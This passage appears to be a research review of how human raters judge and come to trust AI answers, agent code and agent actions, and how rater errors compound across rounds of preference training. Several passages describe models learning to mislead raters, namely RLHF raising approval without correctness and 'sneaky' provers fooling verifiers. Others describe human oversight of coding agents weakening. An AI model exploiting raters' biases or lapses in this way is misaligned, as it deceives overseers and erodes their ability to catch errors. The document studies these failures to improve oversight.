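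Longer explanations made people more confident in the answers, but no better at telling correct answers from incorrect ones. For GPT-3.5, the long explanations had a median of 115 words and the short ones 34, while a third version gave only the answer and a phrase such as "I am not sure". Across the three models, the average AUC was 0.54 with long explanations and 0.57 with no explanation.

Matching the wording to the model's internal confidence improved both calibration and discernment, but the researchers simulated the matching afterwards by keeping only the ratings where the wording happened to fit. They also chose the cut-offs between "unsure", "somewhat sure" and "sure" that worked best on the same data, which makes the result look better than it should. For GPT-3.5, the average AUC across all the cut-offs they tried was 0.65 and the average calibration error was 0.20, both still better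 than with ordinary wording.

Better-matched wording did not help people answer the multiple-choice questions. They chose the model's answer 82% of the time. When they chose a different answer, they were right only 33% of the time, while the model's answer was right on 39% of those questions. People can recognise that an answer is doubtful without knowing the correct one, but a rater who only has to accept or reject an answer may not need to know it.

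### "I'm not sure, but…"

Kim, Liao and colleagues (2024), in *I'm Not Sure, But…*, tested hedged wording with 404 people, who each answered eight yes-or-no medical questions and could look things up. Most also saw answers from a fictional AI search engine, which was right on four of the eight. Some participants saw half of the AI's answers begin with a first-person hedge, such as "I'm not sure, but it seems", and others saw half begin with an impersonal one, such as "It's not clear, but it seems".

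| Condition | Agreed with right AI answers | Agreed with wrong AI answers | Overall accuracy | Confidence in own answer (1–5) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No AI shown | 77.9% | 35.3% | 74.2% | 4.22 |
| AI, no hedges | 88.5% | 67.0% | 63.9% | 4.30 |
| AI, impersonal hedges | 88.7% | 59.9% | 67.9% | 4.27 |
| AI, first-person hedges | 90.2% | 52.2% | 72.8% | 4.34 |

First-person hedges reduced agreement with wrong answers by about 15 percentage points without reducing agreement with right ones. Impersonal hedges had a weaker effect that could be due to chance. People's confidence in their final answers hardly differed between the groups, even though the groups' accuracy ranged from 64% to 74%. A developer who relied on raters' stated confidence would not have noticed that one group was much less accurate.

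The hedges were added to answers at random, so they gave no clue about which answers were wrong. People must have become better at judging the answers for another reason, probably because hedges prompted them to check. They were more likely to report searching the internet when an answer had a first-person hedge. Among people who reported searching, the hedge itself mainly made them stricter. They agreed with about 93% of right answers without a hedge and 89% with one, and with about 56% of wrong answers without a hedge and 48% with one. Their *d′*, a measure of how well they told right answers from wrong ones, was about 1.3 in both cases. A rater with 30 seconds and no chance to search might therefore only become stricter.

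Small differences in wording can have large effects on whether people rely on an answer. *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024) reports that people in a simulated trivia task relied on an answer 4% of the time when it began with "I'm not sure, maybe it's", 52% with "I'm pretty sure it's", 84% with "I am sure it's" and 96% with "I am certain it's". These percentages are all multiples of four, which suggests only about 25 judgements per phrase, so differences between similar phrases may be due to chance.

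Confident wording can also lead people to reject an answer. *Humans incorrectly reject confident accusatory AI judgments* (2025) reports that people wrongly rejected confident AI judgements that accused someone. But hedging has a drawback for the developer, because Kim's participants were less willing to use the system in future if it hedged in the first person. If raters react the same way, preference training could teach a model to hedge less even when uncertainty is justified.

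### After a confidently wrong answer

People can start to discount a model's confidence after it has been confidently wrong. Dhuliawala, Zouhar and colleagues (2023) studied this in *A Diachronic Perspective on User Trust in AI under Uncertainty*, using a betting game that lasted about seven minutes. Participants saw 60 questions, each with an AI system's answer and its confidence as a percentage. They decided whether the answer was right, bet up to 10 cents on that decision and then learned the result. The questions had fictional premises, so participants had to rely on the displayed confidence rather than their own knowledge.

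At first, the system's confidence was a good guide to whether its answers were right. Right answers had a confidence between 45% and 85% and wrong ones between 20% and 55%, so any answer above 55% was right. One group then saw five wrong answers in a row with a confidence of 70% or more, before the system returned to normal. This group bet 5 cents on average, compared with 7 cents for people who never saw the misleading answers. Seeing five right answers with very low confidence reduced people's bets less.

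In a follow-up, the researchers varied the number of misleading answers.

| Confidently wrong answers | Average bet, up to question 40 | Average bet, after question 40 | Correct decisions, up to question 40 | Correct decisions, after question 40 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 6.6 cents | 6.8 cents | 92% | 92% |
| 1 | 6.2 cents | 6.4 cents | 87% | 88% |
| 5 | 5.4 cents | 5.3 cents | 86% | 90% |
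| 9 | 5.6 cents | 5.8 cents | 72% | 84% |

These figures cover only the questions after the misleading answers. People who had seen five misleading answers were soon judging the system almost as well as people who had seen none, but they kept making smaller bets. They seem to have relearned what the displayed confidence meant but remained less willing to act on it. Their caution is understandable, since the displayed confidence had always been reliable before those answers.

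People may react less strongly outside the laboratory. *Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations* (Ryser, Allwein and Schlippe, 2025) surveyed 192 people, mostly in Germany and Switzerland, about false but plausible statements by chatbots. When asked how such errors had affected their trust, 49% of users reported no change, 20% a minor loss and 31% a significant loss. Some of those losses probably came from seeing an example in the survey itself.

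### Assertive and long answers

*Human Feedback is not Gold Standard* (Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo, 2023) provides the best-known evidence that raters miss more errors when answers are written assertively. The researchers instructed several language models to answer either authoritatively or cautiously, and in either complex or simple language. Separate groups of online workers rated the answers' quality, marked their errors, and rated how assertive and complex they were. To estimate the true error rates, the researchers carefully checked 300 examples for each type of error themselves.

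The workers missed many factual errors, especially in assertive answers. They also marked more factual errors in cautious answers than in ordinary ones, although the researchers had found fewer in the cautious ones. Complex language did not have the same effect as assertive language. The workers reported about as many factual errors in complex answers as in simple ones, although the researchers found fewer in the complex ones.

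Quality ratings correlated with assertiveness (0.68) and complexity (0.53). These correlations don't show that assertiveness caused the high ratings, because good answers may also sound more assertive. Workers also marked answers to the wrong prompt as less factual, even though they were told to judge facts independently of the prompt. Their poor general impression of these answers had affected their judgement of the facts, and a good impression could do the same.

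Length is harder to separate from quality because a longer answer may be more useful. According to an analysis of AI judges described in *Do Chatbot LLMs Talk Too Much?* (2026), longer answers win mainly because they contain more information. *Judging the Judges* (2026) tested AI judges on pairs of original and expanded answers, and on pairs of complete answers and ones that had been cut short. Gemini Pro, Gemini Flash and Llama favoured the expanded answers. Claude slightly favoured the originals but chose the complete answer over the shortened one 96% of the time, so a judge can value completeness without rewarding length.

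Some newer reward models favor concise answers. In *One Bias After Another* (2026), an older reward model picked the correct solution to a school mathematics problem 84% of the time when that solution was verbose, but only 50% when it was concise. A newer model from AllenAI picked it 56% of the time when it was verbose and 81% when it was concise. The bias can therefore reverse, and a developer who assumes that reward models always favor longer answers could correct for it in the wrong direction. Both tests involved AI judges or reward models, so they do not show that people's taste for length has changed.

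### The rater's confidence in their own view

When an AI answer contradicts what a rater believes, the rater has to decide which is more likely to be right. Suppose the question has two possible answers, the rater is right with probability *s* and the AI with probability *r*, and their errors are independent. The probability that the rater is right and the AI wrong is *s*(1 − *r*), and the probability of the reverse is (1 − *s*)*r*. So when they disagree, the AI is more likely to be right if *r* is larger than *s*.

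A rater who misjudges their own accuracy, *s*, will accept or reject the wrong answers even with an accurate view of the AI. Suppose the AI is right 75% of the time. An overconfident rater who is right 60% of the time but feels 85% sure will keep their own answer when they disagree with the AI, although the AI is right in two-thirds of those cases. An underconfident rater who is right 85% of the time but feels only 60% sure will accept the AI's answer, although their own is right in about two-thirds of those cases. *It Matters How You Say It* (2026) cites psychological research that fits this pattern, in which overconfident people ignored corrections and underconfident people gave up correct intuitions to rely on advice.

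An example in *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (2026) shows how an argument can sway unsure raters. Three raters without help chose the better of two answers, each with 50% confidence. Three others first read an AI-written argument that praised the worse answer as "more complete and nuanced", and all three chose that answer, one with full confidence. In another example, all three assisted raters accepted the AI's wrong conclusion but were less confident than the unassisted raters who had answered correctly. Both examples were selected because the help had failed, so they can't be used to estimate how often this happens.

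People's confidence is a poor guide to whether they need help judging AI answers. In Steyvers and colleagues' study, people who claimed to know a subject well were not clearly better at telling when GPT-3.5 was right about it. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, people's confidence in their own decisions averaged about 5.8 out of 7 when the AI's advice was right and 5.7 when it was wrong. The AI's displayed certainty made more difference, with people's confidence averaging 5.9 when the AI showed high certainty and 5.6 when it showed low certainty.

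Experts may be harder to sway, but they still miss errors. In *EduPanel* (2026), experts checked an AI system's assessments of teaching videos, and some of the assessments contained planted errors. The experts disagreed with 44% of the planted errors and 10% of the correct outputs. They changed their own ratings of the videos 21% of the time after an error and 17% after a correct output, so most of the errors they missed did not alter their own judgement. A developer who recorded only whether the experts agreed with the AI would still have collected many false acceptances.

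### What "more sophisticated" can mean

A new model's "more sophisticated" answers can be better, more polished or harder to check, and each of these changes affects acceptance differently. The table starts with the rater from the earlier examples, who accepts 80% of good answers and 20% of bad ones, and shows each change separately.

| Change in the answers | Good answers per 100 | Share of good accepted | Share of bad accepted | Overall acceptance | Bad answers accepted per 100 |
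| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 60 | 80% | 20% | 56% | 8 |
| Better | 80 | 80% | 20% | 68% | 4 |
| More polished | 60 | 91% | 37% | 69% | 15 |
| Harder to check, rater leans towards accepting | 60 | 76% | 58% | 69% | 23 |
| Harder to check, rater leans towards rejecting | 60 | 42% | 24% | 35% | 10 |

Polish makes good and bad answers more impressive by the same amount, so the rater accepts more of both. When answers are harder to check, good and bad ones look more alike, and acceptance then depends on what the rater does when in doubt. In three of the rows, acceptance rises to almost the same level, but the number of bad answers accepted ranges from 4 to 23.

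Some long technical answers are good. In *Artificial Intelligence Can Match Domain Experts in Evidence Extraction and Critical Appraisal* (2026), AI models answered questions about research papers on microbes and cancer. Their long answers overlapped with experts' answers about as much as the experts' answers did with one another. But GPT-5 scored the overlap, and an answer can share most of an expert's points and still contain a serious mistake.

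Polished writing can impress experts too, at least briefly. In *LLM-as-a-Judge is Bad, Based on AI Attempting the Exam* (2025), AI models took a qualifying exam for Poland's National Board of Appeal, which included writing a legal judgment. The judgments looked formally correct and well written, and at first they seemed legally valid even to the jury. None was at once consistent, logically sound and based on the right provisions, and some cited laws that do not exist. Training on human approval can itself produce misleading polish. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024), Wen, Zhong and colleagues found that such training raised approval with little gain in correctness.

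Citations can have a similar effect if nobody checks them. In *An Expert Schema for Evaluating Large Language Model Errors* (2026), only one of ten experts set out to check the citations in AI answers about scholarly work, although others found wrong ones by chance. Most of these experts preferred that a system admit its limits rather than attempt an unreliable answer. The online workers in Hosking's study, however, rated cautious answers lowest, so feedback from experts and general raters may change a model's style in different ways.

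Answers on advanced subjects can be hard to check even when they are written plainly. *Failure Modes of Large Language Models on Research-Level Mathematics* (2026) points out that one false claim can undermine a proof even if every later step follows correctly from it. A rater who checks only a few steps might miss the false claim.

*Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs* (2024), from OpenAI, is the closest thing to an experiment that separates correctness from ease of checking. Kirchner, Chen and colleagues trained a language model to solve school mathematics problems. When they rewarded only correct final answers, the model became very accurate, but its solutions became harder for people working under time limits to check.

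The researchers then trained the model in rounds against a smaller one, the verifier, which learned to predict whether a solution was correct. They rewarded the larger model for solutions that the verifier scored highly, which had to be correct in its "helpful" role and wrong in its "sneaky" role. Over the rounds, people became better at judging the helpful solutions and worse at judging the sneaky ones, so the same raters' accuracy can rise or fall depending on what the model has learned to write. However, the researchers trained the model on the verifier's scores, not on people's verdicts, so the experiment did not test how raters' trust changes when their own feedback shapes the next round.

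Training the helpful model to write solutions that are easier to check left it less accurate than the model trained only for correctness. *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games* (2026) proposes avoiding this loss by leaving the original solver unchanged and training a second model to rewrite its solutions so that they are easier to check but keep the same final answer. Researchers could also use such rewrites to test Ye and colleagues' suggestion that complexity put raters off.

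## What studies of reviewers over weeks and months have found

If people gradually stop checking AI work, the change should be easiest to see in those who have judged it for weeks or months. Researchers have studied online workers who checked facts for Google DeepMind, programmers who reviewed code written by AI agents, and users of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool. None of these studies measured how the reviewers' verdicts affected the next version of a model, so the results show how people change with experience but not how the whole feedback loop works.

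### Fact-checkers who overtook their assistant

Jain and colleagues ran their DeepMind experiments in three waves, each using sentences from the same set of 1,918, so the answers could not have become better or harder to judge. In the first wave, 475 people worked without help and were right 75.1% of the time.

In the second wave, the researchers compared ten conditions, with about 72 people in each. These raters judged only sentences on which the fact-checking model had lower confidence. Confidence was the share of the model's repeated checks of a sentence that reached the most common verdict, and it was 62% or less for these 280 sentences.

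One group worked alone, eight saw various parts of the model's output, and one saw the model's arguments for both verdicts. On the 280 low-confidence sentences, people working alone were right 67.3% of the time, compared with 73.3% for people who saw search results and selected quotations but not the model's reasoning or verdict. No other form of help made a statistically significant difference to overall accuracy. Accuracy was 68.7% with search results but without the selected quotations, and 64.9% with the opposing arguments.

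The model's reasoning and verdict helped raters when the model was right but misled them when it was wrong. The table shows this for the low-confidence sentences. Its last two columns are *d′*, which measures how well raters told the model's right verdicts from its wrong ones, and *c*, which measures how ready they were to agree with the model (lower means readier).

| What raters saw | Accuracy where the model was right | Accuracy where the model was wrong | Overall accuracy | *d′* | *c* |
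| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No help | 71.3% | 61.5% | 67.3% | 0.85 | −0.14 |
| Search results and quotations | 79.3% | 64.0% | 73.3% | 1.18 | −0.23 |
| Quotations, reasoning and verdict | 86% | about 45% | 69.8% | 0.95 | −0.60 |

Jain and colleagues do not state the 45%, but it can be calculated from the other figures in that row and the model's 60.5% accuracy on these sentences. The values of *d′* and *c* also come from the published accuracies. They suggest that the quotations mainly improved raters' discernment, while the reasoning and verdict mainly made raters agree with the model more often. Even when the researchers offered double pay for getting at least 80% right, raters who saw the reasoning and verdict still did worse than unaided raters on the sentences the model got wrong.

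By the third wave, unaided raters were right on 82.7% of all sentences and 74.1% of the low-confidence ones. The quotations no longer made a significant difference. The fullest form of help, which showed the model's reasoning, verdict and confidence, now reduced accuracy on the low-confidence sentences from 74.1% to 70.0%.

These raters had become much better than the model on the low-confidence sentences, so when they disagreed with it, they were more likely to be right. Yet they followed it often enough to lose four points, even though the display told them that its confidence was low. Because their own judgement had improved, deferring to the model exactly as often as in the second wave would have lowered their scores more than it did then, so the loss does not show that they trusted it more than before. On the full set of sentences, which included many that the model judged with high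 confidence, raters with help still did better than raters without it.

The raters in all three waves of Jain and colleagues' study came from the same pool, but different people could take part each time. Average accuracy could therefore have risen because weaker raters left and better ones stayed, even if nobody had learned anything. Some raters had also practised on other teams' fact-checking tasks. The researchers do not report how much practice each person had or how much time passed between waves, so we can't tell how quickly raters improved.

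A developer who combines several raters' verdicts might have gained less than the figures for individual raters suggest. Majority votes in the third wave were right 85.8% of the time. The paper gives the first-wave figure as 80.6% in one place and 84.7% in another, so the improvement was about five points or about one.

The experiments also measured trust in an assistant rather than in the model that wrote the sentences. The reported accuracies do not separate accepting false sentences from rejecting true ones, so they do not show whether practice made raters stricter or more lenient towards Gemini's answers.

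### Programmers who approved more of the agents' code

Reviewing AI-written code is closer to rating an answer. Programmers usually propose a change to a shared project as a pull request. Before the change goes in, someone reviews it and can approve it, ask for changes or just comment. AI coding agents now submit pull requests too.

*Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) analysed 11,429 reviews of AI agents' pull requests to public projects between January and July 2025. The reviews came from 400 people who had each written at least ten. The overall approval rate rose from 30.1% in the first half of each person's reviews to 36.8% in the second half. Of the 400 reviewers, 52% became more approving, 28% became less approving and 20% did not change.

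The difference is larger between the first and last tenth of people's reviews:

| | First tenth | Last tenth |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Reviews that approved the change | 27.9% | 42.4% |
| Reviews that asked for changes | 11.2% | 5.6% |
| Comments on the code, per review | 1.01 | 0.79 |
| Words in those comments, per review | 18.6 | 13.5 |

Yu and colleagues weigh three explanations. Reviewers may have learned from good results that the agents deserved more trust. They may have approved changes to clear a growing backlog. Or they may have become so used to approving that they stopped looking closely, which psychologists call habituation.

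Yu and colleagues favour habituation as the explanation, mainly because the number of words in comments fell by about 28%. They argue that reviewers who had simply learned to trust the agents would have approved more often but inspected the code as closely as before. Reviewers whose approval rates rose more also tended to show larger drops in comments per review (correlation −0.556). The median time between a pull request being opened and reviewed rose from 3.9 to 13.5 hours, but the researchers think this was mostly time spent waiting in a queue.

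The fall in comments is weaker evidence than it seems, because a reviewer who finds fewer problems will approve more changes and write fewer comments, however carefully they read. If approving reviews contained no comments and all other reviews contained as many as before, the rise in approvals would reduce the average from 1.01 comments per review to 0.81, almost the whole observed fall. If approving reviews contained half as many comments as the others, the average would fall only to 0.92, and most of the decline would need another explanation. Yu and colleagues do not report comments separately for approving reviews.

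People can also check carefully without leaving much trace. In Dissanayake and colleagues' programming experiment, people who caught a silent fault spent 62% of the task without typing, compared with 43% for those who missed it. They also took longer, 10.8 minutes compared with 5.8. Time spent reading would therefore be a useful measure of care, but public code review records show only when a review arrived.

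### Whether the agents' code got better

Yu and colleagues had no direct measure of code quality and acknowledge that higher approval would be reasonable if the agents had improved. The four main agents all received updates during 2025. A reviewer who always approves 60% of good changes and 10% of bad ones would approve 30% of all changes if 40% were good, and 36.5% if 53% were good, a rise about as large as the one in the study. Programmers may also have learned which jobs to give an agent, which would improve the pull requests even without an update.

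In one of several indirect checks, the researchers found that the median size of the agents' pull requests stayed about the same, so reviewers were not simply approving smaller changes. But size is a poor guide to quality, because even a short change can contain a serious mistake.

They also tested whether approval depended on a reviewer's experience or on the date, and found that experience mattered more. However, each reviewer's experience grew as the months passed, and half of the reviewers had written 17 reviews or fewer, so the two effects are hard to separate.

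Among people who reviewed more than one agent's work, approval rose by about 9 to 10 points for each of Copilot, Codex and Devin. Yu and colleagues think the reviewers changed, because one agent's improvement would not explain similar rises for all three. But several agents improving over the same months would also explain them.

Reviewers did not become more lenient in general. In January, they approved 30.7% of the agents' pull requests and 37.8% of those by people in the same projects. By June, the rate for people had fallen to 29.1%, and the agents' rate was about 10 points higher. But we would also expect this pattern if the agents' code had improved and human code had not.

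The choice of reviewers could also exaggerate the trend. Of the 2,494 reviewers in the dataset, Yu and colleagues studied only the 400 who had reviewed at least ten agent pull requests. People who found the agents' work disappointing may have stopped before reaching ten, leaving a group whose opinion of the agents was more likely to rise.

### Looking for habituation in the comments

Yu, Liu and Zhang (2026), in *Beyond Lexical Metrics*, examined the wording of the same 400 reviewers' comments. They expected habituated reviewers' comments to become less varied and less specific before approvals rose, in which case the change could have served as an early warning.

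They found no such decline in 10,104 comments. The vocabulary stayed as varied, and the comments became no more repetitive. Reviewers referred to particular pieces of code as often as before and were just as likely to ask a question or suggest an action. The average length of a comment stayed at about 17.5 words. Changes in how often comments mentioned particular code tended to follow changes in approval, whereas an early warning would have to come before them.

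Measured with a language model that represents the meaning of sentences, each reviewer's later comments did differ from their earlier ones by more than chance would explain, but reviewers changed in different directions. These differences may only mean that the projects had moved on to other work. A classifier that used them to predict whether comments came from the first or second half of a reviewer's record scored 0.74 on a scale from 0 to 1, while always guessing the second half scored 0.71.

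Yu and colleagues again found a rise in approval, from 30.5% to 36.6% when averaged over reviewers, but they used the same reviews, so this is not independent confirmation. The rise was gradual, whereas sudden jumps after updates would have suggested that reviewers were responding to better agents. But reviewers started on different dates, so averaging by experience would have blurred any jumps.

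This follow-up also did not measure code quality or later defects. Its results could mean that reviewers found fewer problems but described them as carefully as before, or that they skimmed most changes and examined a few properly. The unchanged comments therefore weaken the case for habituation but do not rule it out.

### Claude Code users who approved less and interrupted more

Claude Code used to ask by default for permission before each action, such as running a command or changing a file, but users could turn on full auto-approval. According to Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), people with fewer than 50 sessions used full auto-approval in about 20% of them, while people with about 750 sessions used it in over 40%.

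Experienced users also interrupted Claude more often, in around 9% of turns compared with 5% for people with about ten sessions. A turn lasts from when Claude starts working until it finishes, asks a question or is interrupted.

Anthropic interprets the two trends as a change in how people supervise. New users approve each step in advance, while experienced users let Claude work and intervene when something goes wrong. Complacent users would probably interrupt less, so the rise in interruptions is evidence against simple complacency.

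The rise in interruptions is weaker evidence that experienced users pay closer attention. Users who approve each action can refuse a bad one when prompted, but users on auto-approval have to interrupt Claude to stop it. If almost all interruptions happened in auto-approved sessions, doubling the number of those sessions would roughly double the interruption rate, even if people watched no more closely. Anthropic also suggests that experienced users may set harder tasks, which need more human input.

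Users often interrupted Claude for reasons other than to correct it. Anthropic used Claude to sort a sample of 500,000 interruptions by reason. In 32% of them, the user supplied missing technical context or a correction. In another 17%, Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much, and in 7% the user already had enough help to continue alone.

The rise in auto-approval could also reflect which people keep using the tool. The comparison covers people who signed up after 19 September 2025, and Anthropic published it in mid-February 2026. Anyone who reached 750 sessions averaged about five a day, so the most experienced users were unusually enthusiastic.

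Suppose 70% of new users auto-approve 10% of their sessions, the other 30% auto-approve 45%, and nobody's rate ever changes. The average for new users would be about 20%. If users in the first, more cautious group often gave up or used Claude less, they might make up only a tenth of those who reached 750 sessions. The average for those who reached 750 sessions would be about 42%, although no individual had become more trusting. Anthropic could test this by comparing the same people's early and late sessions.

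Some of the rise may also come from users finding a setting they would have preferred from the start. Anthropic makes a similar point about its defaults, which steered new users towards approving each action.

Figures on Anthropic's staff are more useful because they include a measure of quality. From August to December 2025, Claude Code's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled, while the average number of human interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3. The drop in interventions therefore looks like justified trust. However, Claude judged whether the sessions had succeeded, and the users worked for the tool's developer.

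### Planted commands

Anthropic later described users' attention less favourably. *How we built Claude Code auto mode* attributes careless approvals to "approval fatigue", in which people stop paying attention after many requests. *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approved 97% of permission requests. Most commands are probably safe, so that figure alone is not evidence of carelessness. Users did reject 39% of the plans that Claude presented for approval.

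Anthropic hired 1,053 paid testers through a research company and planted one clearly dangerous command among each tester's requests. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it. They refused about 17% of the dangerous commands that came early in a session, but only about 5% of those that came after 50 or more requests. Testers should have refused every planted command, so improvement in the agent cannot explain the decline.

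This is the clearest sign of declining attention in the Claude Code evidence, but it comes from single sessions rather than months of use. The testers were not working on their own projects, so a mistake would have had little consequence for them. Anthropic does not report whether it randomized when each tester saw the dangerous command. If it did not, the testers who reached 50 requests may have been those who clicked fastest from the start. Even early in a session, testers approved about 83% of the dangerous commands, so most of the failures happened before they had much time to become complacent.

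Anthropic also had a commercial interest in the result. It used the study to support auto mode, in which an automatic check replaces the user's review of each action.

### Whether one kind of checking replaces another

For *From Delegation to Action Approval*, Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026) surveyed 203 developers who used coding agents. Those who gave agents more independence were more likely to approve actions without close review, but they were no more likely to use safeguards such as restricting an agent's access. The survey therefore found little sign that people who check actions less make up for it elsewhere, as they should if experienced users have only changed how they supervise.

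Developers who reviewed code carefully were not clearly more careful about approving agents' actions. Of those who carefully reviewed most or all of the code, 61% often approved at least one kind of action without close review, compared with 67% of other developers, a difference that could be due to chance. Frequent approval without close review was more common among developers who knew of a security or privacy incident or a worrying practice involving agents (70%) than among those who did not (43%). This difference remained when Wu and colleagues accounted for how often and how long people had used agents, which matters because heavy users may hear about more incidents.

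The survey recorded developers' self-reported habits at a single time, so it can't show whether those habits had changed. Anthropic's interpretation may still be right, because 57% of developers said they watched the agent's output and intervened when necessary. But the survey is a reason to treat the evidence from Claude Code separately from the evidence from pull requests, since someone who lets an agent run commands freely may still read its finished code line by line.

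Future data from Claude Code will be harder to interpret because the default has changed. Since 14 August 2026, new sessions on Anthropic's individual and team plans have started in auto mode unless the user or an administrator had already chosen another default. If more people now let Claude act without asking, the reason may be only that they have not changed the setting.

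## What rater errors do to preference training over successive rounds

A rater's mistake in preference training changes the reward for the whole next model, whereas a bad change approved by a programmer usually damages only one project. The harm depends more on whether raters err in the same direction than on how many mistakes they make.

### From choices to a reward

Developers usually build reward models on the Bradley–Terry model, a formula from 1952 for ranking things by how often each one beats another. Every answer has a score, and the probability that a rater prefers answer A to answer B depends only on the gap Δ between their scores:

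P(A preferred) = σ(Δ) = 1 / (1 + *e*^(−Δ))

If the two answers are equally good, the gap Δ is 0 and each wins half the time. When Δ is 1, the better answer wins 73% of the time, and when Δ is 2, it wins 88% of the time.

Developers see only the raters' choices, so they train the reward model to give scores that make those choices as likely as possible. If raters pick one kind of answer over another 73% of the time, the reward model learns to score it about 1 point higher. The formula allows for raters who sometimes pick the worse answer, but it counts every such choice as evidence that the two answers are close in quality.

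### Careless mistakes

Suppose that a rater records the opposite of their real preference with probability ε, perhaps by misreading a line or clicking the wrong button. Answer A then wins either because the rater prefers it and records this correctly, or because the rater prefers B and slips:

P(A chosen) = (1 − ε)σ(Δ) + ε(1 − σ(Δ)) = ε + (1 − 2ε)σ(Δ)

Suppose the true reward gap between two answers is 1, and raters accidentally record the opposite choice in 20% of comparisons. The better answer then wins 64% of the time instead of 73%, and a reward model that doesn't account for these slips infers a gap of about 0.57. It still ranks the two answers correctly, but it needs about three times as many comparisons to establish the order with the same confidence. Large gaps shrink the most, because no answer can win more than 80% of the time, which caps the inferred gap at about 1.39.

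Rater errors that shrink every reward gap equally do little harm, because the developer can collect more comparisons or train harder on the weaker reward. Uneven shrinkage is worse. If raters make errors on 5% of comparisons in easy subjects and 35% in hard ones, a true gap of 1 appears as 0.89 in the easy subjects and 0.28 in the hard ones. The same improvement then earns less than a third as much reward where raters struggle, so training will favour the subjects they already judge well.

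An experiment at Meta suggests that scattered disagreement among raters does little harm to reward models. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes how the company trained the models behind its chat characters on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. For each pair of replies, three annotators independently chose the more engaging one. A reward model trained on one randomly selected label per pair matched 71.0% of unanimous choices, compared with 70.9% for a model trained only on unanimous choices and 66.8% for one without this training.

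The same training raised accuracy against single labels only slightly, from 59.0% to 60.2%. A developer who checked progress only against single labels could have concluded that the reward model had stopped learning. Nie and colleagues caution that engagement is a matter of taste, and that factual work may need stricter agreement.

### Mistakes that lean the same way

More comparisons do not help when raters share a preference for something other than quality, such as polish. Suppose polish makes an answer look 0.5 better than it is, on the same scale. A worse but more polished answer then beats the plain one with probability σ(0.5 − Δ), where Δ is how much better the plain answer really is.

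| True gap in favour of the plain answer | Worse answer wins, equal polish | Worse answer wins, more polished |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2 | 12% | 18% |
| 1 | 27% | 38% |
| 0.5 | 38% | 50% |
| 0.3 | 43% | 55% |

Raters' mild preference for polish makes little difference when the true gap in quality between two answers is 2, but when the gap is 0.3, a worse answer that is more polished wins most of the time. A reward model trained on a million such comparisons will assign high confidence to the wrong ranking. If successive rounds leave raters with pairs that are closer in quality, the same preference will decide more of the comparisons.

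Asking several raters and keeping only unanimous verdicts removes most careless mistakes, but it can amplify a preference the raters share. If each of three raters independently has a 55% chance of picking the polished answer, about 65% of the unanimous verdicts will favor it.

The usual accuracy figures don't reveal rater errors, because they compare the reward model with choices by the same kind of rater. *Aligning to Illusions* (Wu, 2026) reports a related problem in which human annotators and AI judges failed to notice when their recorded preferences had been swapped, and standard measures of reward models did not reveal the corrupted labels.

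Training can also magnify raters' shared taste from one round to the next. Developers normally penalise the model for moving too far from its starting point. If β is the strength of that penalty, the optimal model multiplies the odds of one answer over another to the same prompt by *e*^(*d*/β), where *d* is the difference in their rewards. If polished and plain answers are equally good but polish earns a bonus of 0.5, a β of 0.25 raises the odds of a polished answer about 7.4-fold in each round, provided each round's penalty is measured from the latest model.

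| | Polished answers | Pairs where only one answer is polished |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Before training | 20% | 32% |
| After round one | 65% | 46% |
| After round two | 93% | 13% |

The raters' taste for polish stays constant in this example, but its influence on their verdicts rises and then falls. By the end nearly every answer is polished, so the two answers in a pair seldom differ in polish. Someone who examined only the latest comparisons might conclude that the raters had no bias toward polish, even though the model had already learned it. The influence falls this way only for features that an answer either has or lacks. An answer can nearly always be longer or more flattering, so a taste for length or flattery could keep deciding verdicts.

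### Closer contests in Llama 2 and Llama 3

Meta's training of Llama 2, a chat model from 2023, provides an early record of how raters' comparisons change over many rounds. Meta collected about 1.4 million comparisons in 14 weekly batches and periodically trained a new version of the model on them. For each comparison, a rater wrote a prompt, chose between answers from two variants of the model, and marked the choice as significantly better, better, slightly better, or negligibly better or unsure.

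Over successive batches, the share of answer pairs that raters marked "negligibly better or unsure" rose sharply, and the share they marked "significantly better" fell. Meta attributed this to better models producing pairs of equally good answers, which made it hard to choose.

That explanation is plausible, but raters would also be less sure if the answers had become harder to judge. Meta asked them to write simple prompts at first and more complex ones later. The average conversation in a batch grew from 547 tokens (words or parts of words) to 1,008. The company also added new annotators over time. Without gold labels, nobody can tell how many of the "unsure" verdicts reflected real ties rather than real differences that raters could not see.

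A reward model learns little from comparisons that raters are unsure about. Llama 2's reward model for helpfulness predicted the raters' choice 80.7% of the time when they called one answer significantly better, 67.5% when they called it better, 60.9% when slightly better and 54.7% when negligibly better or unsure. Guessing would give 50%. The share of useful comparisons can therefore fall even as the total number grows.

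Meta responded to this when it trained Llama 3 over six rounds in 2024. As the model improved, Meta made the prompts more complex and aimed them at the model's weak areas. It also discarded pairs that raters had marked as nearly equal.

Discarding near-ties should reduce the effect of a mild bias toward polished answers. If the plain answer is better by 0.3 and polish adds 0.5 to how good an answer looks, the polished answer looks better by only 0.2, and a rater would probably mark the pair as a close call. But if polish adds 1.5, the polished answer looks better by 1.2, and the pair probably stays in the data. The filter removes only pairs where the rater's preference is weak, so it can't remove a strong preference for the worse answer.

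Harder prompts should widen the real gaps between answers again, since one variant may succeed where the other fails. But they also make answers harder to check, so raters may miss more of those gaps. Meta trained Llama 3's reward model on all the suitable comparisons available at the time, but used mainly the latest batches to train the language model with DPO. A rater's early mistake could therefore influence the reward model long after the language model had stopped producing the kind of answer that caused it.

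### Fifteen versions of Meta's chat characters

The CharacterFlywheel project gives a more detailed record of repeated rounds. Between January 2024 and April 2025, Meta trained 15 versions of the model, using conversations with each released version as material for the next. Annotators chose the more engaging reply, so there were no gold labels with which to count false acceptances. But the records show how well reward models trained on earlier choices predicted later ones.

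The table shows the accuracy of four successive reward models on four batches of preferences. Each model was trained on all data up to the month shown.

| Reward model trained up to | September 2024 batch | October batch | November batch | December batch |
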